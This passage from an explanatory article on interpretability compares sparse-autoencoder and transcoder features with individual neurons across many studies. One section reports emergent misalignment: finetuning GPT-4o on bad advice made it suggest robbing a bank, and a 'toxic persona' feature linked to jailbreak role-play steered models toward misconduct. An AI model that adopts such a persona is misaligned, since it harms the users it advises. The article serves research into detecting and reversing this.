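Bricken and colleagues also tested how much of what the layer does is captured by all 4,096 features together, beyond the four convincing ones. They replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, measured how much worse the model's predictions became, and compared this with the effect of setting the whole layer to zero. The features recovered 79% of what the layer contributes. For example, if the model's loss were 3.0 normally and 4.0 without the layer, it would be 3.21 with the reconstruction. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5%.

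The 79% counts every feature, including those that nobody can interpret, so it doesn't measure how much of the layer Bricken and colleagues understood. The comparison is also with setting the layer to zero, which does so much damage that almost any replacement looks good next to it. They call the percentage an overestimate for this reason, and mention informal experiments in which a model trained from scratch with a much smaller MLP layer did about as well. They also expect the last part to be the hardest to recover, because each rare feature accounts for very little of the loss.

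The dictionary is also much larger than the layer it describes. The layer has about 131,000 weights, because each of its 512 neurons has 128 input weights and 128 output weights. The autoencoder with 4,096 features has about 4.2 million, or 32 times as many. This is a drawback, but the longer description is still easier to read, because a person can examine features one at a time and most are off on any given token.

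### A fact about the text, or about the model?

An autoencoder finds patterns in activations, which depend on both the model and the text it is reading. Arabic letters tend to appear together in any collection of text. Even an untrained network's activations would reflect some of that regularity, and an autoencoder might turn it into an "Arabic feature" that plays no part in any computation.

Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the entries of each of the model's weight matrices, which kept the same numbers but destroyed everything the model had learned. They then trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't make sense of them. They concluded that training gives the activations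 a richer structure than the text alone would.

The scores only partly support this. The human annotator preferred the trained model's features, but on Claude's activation test the shuffled model's features had the higher median score. A feature that is active on every "file" and nothing else is easy to describe and predict, and when the researchers excluded such single-token features, the trained model's features scored higher. The automated activation scores therefore separate trained from random models effectively only after this exclusion, although Heap and colleagues, who later found that the gap narrows in larger models, describe the original scores as effective at separating the two.

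The better evidence that features reflect the model, and not just the text, comes from their effects on its outputs. The autoencoder's training data contain nothing about how the model uses its activations, so if a feature active on Arabic also promotes Arabic characters, the text alone can't explain the match. Results from the shuffled model support this, since Claude's guesses about which tokens that model's features promoted were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Ablation and forced activation in the trained model also support it.

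This answers the objection that features describe only the text, but it doesn't show that the model computes with these particular features. The neurons active on Arabic text would together have to promote Arabic characters for the model to predict Arabic at all, however someone grouped them. A different dictionary could divide the same activity into other directions, and their outputs might make just as much sense.

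### How many features are there?

A larger dictionary can divide one feature into several, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. Their dictionary with 512 features has one for base64, the one with 4,096 has three, and the one with 16,384 has many more. They suspect that models have clusters of closely related features, which a small dictionary merges and a larger one separates. If so, researchers could start with a small dictionary and use larger ones where more detail matters. Anthropic describes the size as a "knob" for adjusting the level of detail.

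One of the larger dictionaries has more than a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different settings, such as mathematics, physics or machine learning. It would seem simpler for a model to have one feature for "the" and another for each subject. Bricken and colleagues consider two explanations. The penalty may have pushed the autoencoder too far towards using one feature where the model uses two, as in the "Arabic religious writing" example. Or the model itself may have combined features, because they allow sharper predictions. With separate features, the effects on the logits add up, so the physics feature boosts "accelerates" as much after "the" as it would anywhere else, even though a verb is very unlikely there. A combined feature for "the" in physics can promote only physics nouns.

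Bricken et al. think the second explanation is at least partly right. But the penalty would favour combined features whether or not the model has them, so finding them in the dictionary is poor evidence that it does. It would be better evidence if the model made a correct prediction that separate features for "the" and for physics couldn't produce by adding their effects.

Bricken and colleagues accept that there may be no correct number of features. Some things a model represents may vary continuously, and no finite list of separate directions would fully describe those. They also hoped to find a single measure of whether an autoencoder was working, but had to rely on several imperfect signs, including whether the features made sense on inspection. This makes it harder to tell a true account of the model from one that people find readable. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* proposes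 a stricter standard, under which a unit must match a single variable that has a causal role in the model's computation, and splitting the unit further must not improve the explanation. The Arabic feature might meet the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on how much detail the explanation needs, since other Arabic features cover cases it misses.

The one-layer model was always meant as a test case, and there was already some evidence that the method worked on deeper models. In a parallel project, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) found features that scored better than the alternatives on automated tests. They used these features to locate the causes of a model's answers on a grammatical task more precisely than earlier methods had. But cost was a serious concern. For a single layer of 10,000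 neurons, an autoencoder with 100 features per neuron would have about 20 billion weights, and Bricken and colleagues thought that training autoencoders for a large model might cost more than training the model itself. Anthropic nevertheless judged that the main obstacle was now engineering, not science. Within eight months, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues had extracted interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized commercial model, as they reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024).

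## Are learned features better units than neurons?

The case for features looked strong when Templeton and colleagues published their features from Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Bricken and colleagues had studied a one-layer model that could only continue text, whereas Sonnet was a working assistant. Some of Sonnet's features responded to flattery, deception or security flaws in code, and most of the features had no closely correlated neuron in the earlier layers. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features and covered the residual stream halfway through the model.

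The best-known of these features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. Templeton and colleagues tested it by clamping, which holds a feature's activation at a chosen value α while the model writes. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the procedure, which keeps the part of the stream that the autoencoder can't rebuild. For a stream vector x and a feature with direction d and natural activation f, it comes down to this:

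new x = x + (α − f) × d

Setting the feature to ten times its highest recorded activation made Sonnet describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that strengthening the feature was enough to produce the behaviour, though at a level the feature never reaches without intervention.

### Features for bad characters

The most detailed work linking features to a lasting tendency is OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). It builds on a finding by Betley and colleagues (2025) that finetuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also makes it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that finetuning on bad advice has the same effect. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect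 answers, and finetuned copies of GPT-4o on one set at a time. When they asked a copy trained on incorrect car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

They then looked for what had changed inside the models, using an autoencoder with 2.1 million features trained on GPT-4o's middle layer:

1. They ran the models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misconduct, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most after finetuning.
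2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features, and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.
3. They steered the misaligned copies in the opposite direction with the same ten, and read the passages on which each feature was most active.

The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get round a chatbot's safety training by having it play such a character. Adding it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the finetuned copies. Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend breaking the law more often but did not increase factual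 errors, while steering with a satire feature produced factual errors.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned these personas from its original training text. Finetuning on bad answers strengthens whatever makes bad answers more likely, including a villainous persona, which also makes the villain's other behaviours more likely. This explains why narrow training has broad effects, which a label alone would not. It also fits their results from mixing good and bad data. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only when bad answers made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data.

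*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports related features in four open models. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and made misaligned models behave almost normally. The researchers searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

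These results are much closer to what people usually mean by behaviour than continuing Arabic text is. But the search was fairly easy, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because they already knew which behaviour to look for, had prompts that brought it out, and were comparing models that differed only by a short round of finetuning. They report making more progress, more quickly, with features than with simpler methods, but their main experiments don't repeat the search with neurons. So the persona results show that features can be good units, but not that neurons would have been worse.

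### Features with holes in them

A feature can have a sensible label and still be inactive on cases that clearly fit it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied this using the first letters of words, where the correct answer is always clear. In the small model Gemma-2-2B, one feature seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a feature for the word "short" was active instead.

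The "short" feature was representing "starts with S" in place of the main feature. The "starts with S" component of its direction is only about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount. Chanin and colleagues found that ablating the "short" feature made the model much less likely to name S as the first letter. Ablating it had no significant effect when they first removed the "starts with S" component from its direction.

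They call this absorption, and the sparsity penalty explains it. As in the "Arabic religious writing" example, one combined feature incurs a smaller penalty than two separate ones. Since "short" always starts with S, the autoencoder loses nothing by including "starts with S" in the feature for "short" and switching the general feature off for that word. In a toy experiment with four known features, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another.

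Feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues had already described, is less harmful than absorption. If a feature for the letter L splits into one for capitals and one for small letters, a researcher can find both and use them together. With absorption, the general feature keeps its plausible label but fails to activate in some cases that nobody would guess. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. A feature for deception could therefore be unreliable for detecting it, because the feature might not activate on the kinds of deception that have their own features.

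### One model, many dictionaries

Everyone who studies the neurons of Qwen3-8B studies the same units, but a dictionary also depends on how its training went. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired up the features so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.)

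Separate training runs shared 42% of their features when each dictionary had about 33,000 features for the small model Pythia-160M, and 30% when each had 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one dictionary appeared in none of the others. Many of these had accurate labels, so a single run misses many features that people could interpret.

Learned features have a partial defence. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty, like those Bricken and colleagues used, are more consistent than the newer kind in most of these experiments, and earlier studies of GPT-2 found that over 90% of features recurred, though in smaller dictionaries. Two dictionaries might also divide the same family of concepts differently without either being wrong. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of what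 the model "truly" uses. Anyone who says that a model has a feature for something should at least check that it turns up in a second run.

High label scores can't replace that check, because features from random networks often score about as well as features from trained ones. Heap and colleagues took Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. They then trained autoencoders on the randomized models and had a language model judge whether each feature's label picked out the right tokens. Scores fell to near chance only when every occurrence of a token got a fresh random vector.

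The likely reason is that many of these features respond to a single token, as Bricken and colleagues' results with a shuffled model had already suggested. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that trained models' features are meaningless. In trained models, but not in random ones, features in deeper layers respond to a wider range of tokens. The scores don't measure this difference.

### Losing to simpler methods

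If features are the model's own concepts, a classifier built from a few of them should learn quickly and cope well with unfamiliar examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they picked the ordinary classifier that did best on a validation set and measured its performance on new examples. Then they added feature-based classifiers to the candidates and picked again. A feature-based classifier was chosen for 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Feature-based classifiers gave no overall advantage when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, and they often did worse when the test examples differed from the training ones, for instance by being in another language.

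*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma models. One very simple method, difference in means, takes the average activation vector on texts that contain a concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't. To score steering, another model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which heavily penalises failure on any one of them.

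| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Asking a model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| Feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | – | 0.615 |

The detection result reflects the quality of the published labels more than that of the features. Choosing the feature by its activity instead of its label raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words did nearly as well, so this test can't show that any method has found a concept rather than vocabulary. The steering result is worse for features, because the better-chosen ones steered no better.

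Jørgensen and Hansen replied in May 2026 that AxBench had used poor labels and a single steering strength for all features. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and looked for features whose activity matched users' tags. They then checked each feature's effect on the model's output and chose a steering strength for each one. On several of the sites, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. The comparison with LoRA is loose because they reused its AxBench score instead of rerunning it on their own concepts. Prompting also did better on their concepts than on AxBench's, which suggests that the new concepts were easier. Still, the features did nearly as well as prompting at getting the concept into the text, so AxBench seems to have understated what well-chosen features can do.

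However, the method needs labelled examples, and anyone who has those could use difference in means. A more convincing defence is that features help researchers find things they didn't know to look for. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* cites a 2025 paper by Peng and colleagues titled *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. OpenAI's toxic persona feature is a good example, since nobody had texts labelled that way. But neurons don't need labelled examples either, so this defence doesn't show that features are better than neurons.

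### Transcoder features that turn out to be neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) made the missing comparison in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They studied transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer's map from input to output. Researchers have used transcoders to trace how models reach their answers. Each transcoder feature has an encoder direction, which it reads from the residual stream, and a decoder direction, which it writes back. If transcoders find units that neurons obscure, most features shouldn't look like neurons.

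A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, so Shabalin and Piotrowski first had to work out a single direction to compare. When the gate value g is large, the activation is roughly g × u, so a small change in the input x has the most effect if it points along

u × w_gate + g × w_in

This is the direction of w_in + w_gate when g and u are both about 3, and of w_in − w_gate when g is 3 and u is −3, so each pole has its own input direction.

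They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder directions both match those of one neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 in most of the analysis. Chance can't produce such matches, because two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. In most transcoders the neuron features form a separate cluster, so the exact cut-off doesn't matter much. The neuron's activation also predicts whether the feature is active, with a median AUROC of at least 0.977. In the Gemma layer they examined most closely, the typical neuron feature is active only about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the same tokens.

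Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neuron features in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. These features are usually a minority of the dictionary, but on average they are active more than ten times as often as the others. They are rare in early layers, but two thirds of the way through the models they account for over half of all feature activations in most of the transcoders (the range is 38% to 83%).

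The share also depends on how the transcoder was trained. For Gemma 3 4B, a public transcoder gets 64% of its activations from neuron features at that depth. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their own transcoders for a layer at about the same depth and found a share of only 13% to 25%, using a slightly stricter cut-off. So "over half" holds for popular public transcoders but not for all transcoders.

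### Which transcoder features can be trusted?

They trained two transcoders from different random starts at each of several sizes, then checked which features recurred, using much the same test as Paulo and Belrose. The last column gives the difference between the previous two columns.

| Features in the dictionary | Found in both runs | Of these, neuron features | Other features found in both |
|---|---|---|---|
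| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 2,200 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 3,400 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 5,400 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 11,500 |

At every dictionary size, about nine in ten neuron features recur, but only about 1% of the other features do in the largest dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that most of what transcoders reliably learn is neurons, and that larger dictionaries add little. The first conclusion holds except at the largest size. The second is too pessimistic because, although larger dictionaries add many unstable features, the number of recurring features that aren't neurons also grows about fivefold down the table.

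Part of the instability comes from the training method. In one of the two kinds of transcoder studied, the features that didn't match neurons often stayed close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48, while those that did match had moved completely away from theirs. In the other kind, most features that were ever active had moved a long way, whether or not they matched neurons.

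Their other test compares how a transcoder and the real layer respond to small changes in their input. The Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, describes this response for each token. In the same Gemma layer, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the real layer's. Neuron features alone did equally well, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. The test favours neurons, because the real layer's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each neuron. Even so, features that represented genuine combinations of neurons should improve the match, and these add almost nothing. The test covers only small changes, so the features could still be better at predicting the effects of larger interventions.

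Earlier work had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that match these neurons. Removing the features' contributions cut the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

### What transcoders do better

Transcoders are clearly better at reproducing a layer's output. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons on each token in Gemma 3 4B, the result was further from the true output than the layer's average output was. After they trained a linear correction for the neurons, the neurons preserved the model's next-token probabilities better than transcoders did, but still reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. They take this to mean that some of what transcoders capture doesn't affect the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours neurons, because the correction was trained partly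 to preserve those probabilities and the transcoders were not.

Transcoders are also better than neurons at detecting very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases such as "social security", and made the task harder by including examples that contained only one of the two words. For each phrase, they found the single unit that best detected it and checked whether the passage that most activated that unit contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of phrases with a public Gemma transcoder and for none with the model's neurons. For a Qwen model, the figure was 21.7% with one of their own transcoders, but only 2.6% with another and 0.6% with neurons. Part of the advantage must therefore come from how a transcoder is trained. Neurons did much better, at 20.1%, in a newer Gemma model that has many small MLPs in each layer and uses only a few of them for each token.

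Transcoders' other advantage is at weaker activations. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, saw ten passages for each of two units and had to say which unit another highlighted passage belonged to. When all the passages came from the units' strongest activations, it did about equally well with neurons and features. When they came from the whole range of activation strengths, it did noticeably worse with neurons than with features. A label based on top examples is therefore a less reliable guide to a neuron's moderate activity than to a feature's.

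A small example suggests how transcoders do this. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer are active, and none is specific to red. The transcoder has features that combine two to four neurons and respond to red alone. This looks like a real combination that someone studying the neurons separately would miss.

### Which unit wins on which test

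Shabalin and Piotrowski also reran Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks. With one unit per task and poles counted separately, neurons had a higher average AUROC than the learned dictionary in all nine comparisons. For Gemma 3 4B, neurons averaged 0.877 and the transcoder 0.849. Neurons did better on 70 tasks, the transcoder did better on 18, and the rest were tied.

| Test | Better unit | Qualification |
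|---|---|---|
| Detecting a fairly broad concept with one unit | neurons | by a small margin |
| Staying the same when researchers repeat the analysis | neurons | most features that match neurons are stable too |
| Preserving the model's predictions | neurons | only after a trained correction |
| Matching the layer's response to small changes | neurons | the test suits them |
| Coherence of the strongest activations | neither | – |
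| Coherence of weaker activations | transcoder features | – |
| Reproducing the layer's output | transcoder features | – |
| Responding to one particular phrase | transcoder features | depends heavily on training |
| Steering a lasting tendency | unknown | the persona studies tested features |

For the later layers of the models tested, it makes more sense to start with neurons, because they take no work to find and a popular transcoder would mostly return the same units. A dictionary is more likely to be worth the effort in early layers, for rare phrases, or when a neuron's moderate activations don't fit its label.

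## Were neurons given up too soon?

Starting with neurons would have been unusual advice in 2023. Anthropic (2023) wrote in its paper on the one-layer model that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", and much of the field turned to studying learned features instead. Since late 2025, several groups have returned to studying neurons, in much larger models, and got far better results.

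Some of these groups measured how few neurons a model needs for a task, and others measured how many functions each neuron serves. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the other, because a model could need only 200 neurons for a task and still use each of them for five unrelated things elsewhere.

### How many neurons does a task need?

Arora and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence patterns, they chose a circuit using 300 pairs of sentence openings, with one singular and one plural opening in each pair, and tested it on 40 new pairs.

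A good circuit should manage the task alone, and the rest of the model should fail without it. Arora and colleagues score both conditions using D, the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one:

faithfulness = (D with only the circuit − D with nothing) ÷ (D in the intact model − D with nothing)

"With nothing" means with every unit held at its average activation over the task's sentences. Suppose D is 4.0 in the intact model and 0 with nothing. A circuit that gives 3.8 by itself then has a faithfulness of 0.95. To measure completeness, they ablate the circuit, leave everything else running and apply the same formula. If D is then 0.2, completeness is 0.05. Despite the name, a low score is good, because it means the circuit left out little of importance.

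Both scores were close to perfect with about 200 neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, and Arora and colleagues counted the same neuron separately at each token, so the pool they chose from was even larger. Circuits built from the features of public sparse autoencoders had to be about as large to do as well. The comparison slightly favoured the features, because those circuits could also include, as a separate unit, whatever the autoencoders failed to reconstruct.

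Neurons had done much worse in earlier comparisons of this kind. Arora and colleagues made two changes, the simpler of which was to measure in a different place.

Earlier researchers had mostly used the entries of the MLP's output as their "neurons". These come after the down-projection, the step that multiplies each neuron's activation by its output vector and adds up the results. One active neuron changes thousands of those entries, each by a little, so a circuit in which only that neuron matters may need thousands of output entries to describe it. Using the activations from before the down-projection instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

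The other change was in attribution, the method of estimating how much each neuron contributes. Ablating every neuron in turn would take hundreds of thousands of runs, so researchers instead multiply the difference in a neuron's activation between the two sentences of a pair by the derivative of D, which is how fast D changes as that activation changes.

A derivative describes only small changes, though. Suppose raising a neuron's activation from 0 to 5 raises D by 4, but nearly all of the increase comes before the activation reaches 2. At 5 the derivative is close to zero, so the estimate would miss the neuron. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the derivative over several points between the two activations (ten in these experiments). Each point needs its own backward pass through the model, and the result can still be noisy in a deep network.

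Arora and colleagues instead used a method called RelP, which treats the nonlinear parts of the network as constants, fixed at the values they took on the prompt. These parts include the attention weights, the rescaling of the residual stream and the factor between 0 and 1 in each neuron's gate. Because they are held constant, RelP needs only a single backward pass.

Gated neurons need one correction. For example, a neuron with g = 3 and u = 2 has an activation of 5.7. With the gate's factor fixed at 0.95, the activation is 0.95 × g × u. Multiplying g by the activation's derivative with respect to g gives a contribution of 5.7, and doing the same for u gives another 5.7. The total is 11.4, twice the activation, so RelP halves each contribution.

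Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than features did with integrated gradients, but the difference disappeared with RelP. Arora and colleagues used the simplified network only to choose the neurons and tested the circuits on the real model, so the better scores don't come from the simplification. They also report supporting results for two Gemma models.

The method also worked when the researchers chose neurons by comparing each activation with zero instead of using the matched sentences. This matters for less tidy behaviours such as flattery, for which nobody can write a minimal pair.

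The 200 neurons produce the verb with help from the other neurons, which stay at their average over sentences that all lead up to a verb. Those averages can supply everything the sentences have in common, so the circuit has to supply only the difference between singular and plural. The circuit also covers only one narrow task. On 30 more varied prompts, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a small set of features from one kind of transcoder still accounted for more of the model's computation than an equally small set of neurons did, while features from another kind didn't.

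### From Dallas to Austin

Agreement takes a person only one step, but Arora and colleagues also traced a question that takes two steps: "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had used a form of transcoder to show a model going from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

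They kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five likeliest next tokens, apart from a few excluded by hand. That left 257 neurons. They then picked 23 of these whose machine-written descriptions seemed especially meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups, which match the groups of features that Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model.

| Group | Neurons | What some of them respond to |
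|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | capitals in English text, capitals in several languages, Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | states in English text, states in several languages, statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston, various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | phrases about capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" |

Some of the group names fit the individual neurons only loosely. Neither of the "Dallas" neurons is specific to Dallas, and the "say Austin" group includes a neuron described as responding to words ending in "un". Each name describes its group's role in answering this question, which a person who read only the neuron descriptions might not have guessed.

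To check the roles, Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's new answer. Five of the six groups changed the top answer in a way that fitted the group's name. For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but of another state. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer. The researchers chose a separate factor for each group, which made success more likely. A negative factor also reverses the sign of a gated neuron's activation, and the neuron may have a different role at that sign.

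The test of a single neuron is more impressive. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 belongs to the "say a capital" group, and its description mentions the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues varied its activation from zero to twice its normal value on 50 questions about different cities. For most of the questions, this was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas" for the question about Dallas. The model still identified the right state but didn't give its capital, as we would expect if this neuron helps to get from a state to its capital.

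Few neurons have that much influence alone, as the ablation results for French and for quiz answers showed. Arora and colleagues chose the circuit's 23 readable neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, and the other 234 contributed to the answer too. They accept that a fairly complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Mapping the connections between neurons makes this harder, because getting over 80% faithfulness for subject–verb agreement took about 100,000 connections.

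### Strong activations and what they predict

Tigges and colleagues, at Goodfire, asked how much of a whole model's ordinary work depends on strong activations. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router sends each token to a few of them. This model also has a shared expert, which processes every token.

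In each layer, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations, set the other 92.2% to zero and left the shared expert alone. The loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss had started at 2, this would lower the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 6%. That drop is small, though not negligible, given how many of these neurons were switched off on every token.

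They then studied what the strong activations do by tracing, for each neuron, which earlier neurons had made it active and which later neurons used its output. They sorted these patterns into groups called modes. Two passages on different subjects belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in both, so a neuron that seems to have several roles when judged by a list of texts may have only one. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One exception is a neuron for Colorado that has a rare "tornado" mode.

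AI agents wrote the descriptions after running experiments on the neurons. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways:

- Given a description, another model could tell whether the neuron would be active in a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the real activations undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the damage that was possible to undo.
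- A model used the description to write new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to rule out. It seldom resembles the text that activates a given neuron. If a neuron responds only to the *Titanic*, the description "ships" would still pass almost every time. Strong activations are also rare, so even a small error rate produces many false matches, as with the one-layer model's features. If a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, a judge that is right 95% of the time would pick out about 51 passages, only one of which strongly activates the neuron.

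The 73% is more convincing because it weights errors by how much they harm the model's predictions. The correlation that Bills and colleagues used measures how closely a prediction follows the real activations, whether or not the differences matter to the model. If ablating a neuron raised the loss by 0.10, and at most 0.08 of that were recoverable, a score of 73% would mean that the description recovered about 0.058. The result applies to strong activations, though, and a model could depend on a weaker response that the description doesn't cover.

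The newly written texts address a different concern, that a description might only summarise the passages the agents happened to read. Such a summary would be a poor guide to writing text that activates the neuron even more strongly. But this test can't reveal a missing mode, because a description that covered Colorado and left out tornadoes could easily pass it.

### How many jobs does a neuron have?

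The figure that drew the most attention comes from an essay by Cammarata, who also co-authored the work by Tigges and colleagues that came out a month later. From what he calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He reports similar results for other models, including some with trillions of parameters.

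Cammarata acknowledges that these numbers depend on where he draws the lines. One of Qwen's neurons responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. The strongest activations alone suggest one job, but including weaker ones might raise the count to two or three. Cammarata thinks that including weak activations mostly adds related things and seldom makes a clear neuron look arbitrary. In the sets he examined more closely, again judging by strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures, which matches the sum of his 90% and 7%. He warns that these samples were small.

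The tools matter as well. Cammarata's automated tool listed some unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron. When he looked into them, he found that the neuron was often active just before the word "boat". The tool had missed this because it used only the text before each token.

That explanation makes sense, since the model's purpose is to predict the next word, but it also makes the test easier to pass. Someone who finds no connection in the earlier text can look for one in the words that follow, and with two places to look, some unrelated inputs will seem connected by chance. Bolukbasi and colleagues found apparent patterns along random directions in BERT about as often as for its neurons, so the 90% would be more informative if it could be compared with the same audit of random directions in Qwen.

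In work for a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap asked whether a neuron's output vector stands for one concept or several. To read the vector, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a tool that translates a vector in the middle of a model into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that the lens averages Jacobians (matrices of derivatives) over many positions in text. Roughly, it estimates which words the model becomes more likely to use when the vector is added to the residual stream.

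Shone and Dunlap's work addresses three common objections to neurons:

| Objection | What Shone and Dunlap found |
|---|---|
| One neuron responds to several unrelated things | a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer |
| Representations change from layer to layer | a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers |
| Facts are spread over many neurons | this is usually true, but the neurons involved mostly stand for related concepts |

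The 1% figure is fairly strong evidence against the kind of superposition in which neurons constantly push the model towards unrelated concepts and other neurons cancel the mistakes. But it is compatible with neurons that respond to very different texts, such as the "John" neuron, whose automatic description doesn't mention John.

However, a lens that produces words can't show a second concept if no word expresses it. Some positions in the text also add noise to the average, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey have built an improved version of the lens. The original could therefore misread some neurons, in either direction.

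To address the objection about layers, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another and checked whether they still had the same effect. If a neuron in layer 10 adds "John", its vector should mean much the same in layer 20. This consistency makes it possible to describe neurons throughout a model in one set of terms. Learned features don't automatically have it, because researchers often train a separate dictionary for each layer.

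Their result on facts is less encouraging for anyone hoping to remove a fact by switching off one neuron. But a researcher can still trace how the model recalled the fact, one related concept at a time, much as in the steps from Dallas to Austin.

### Larger models need more neurons

All the sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token, whereas Tigges and colleagues fixed the number of neurons and measured the loss.

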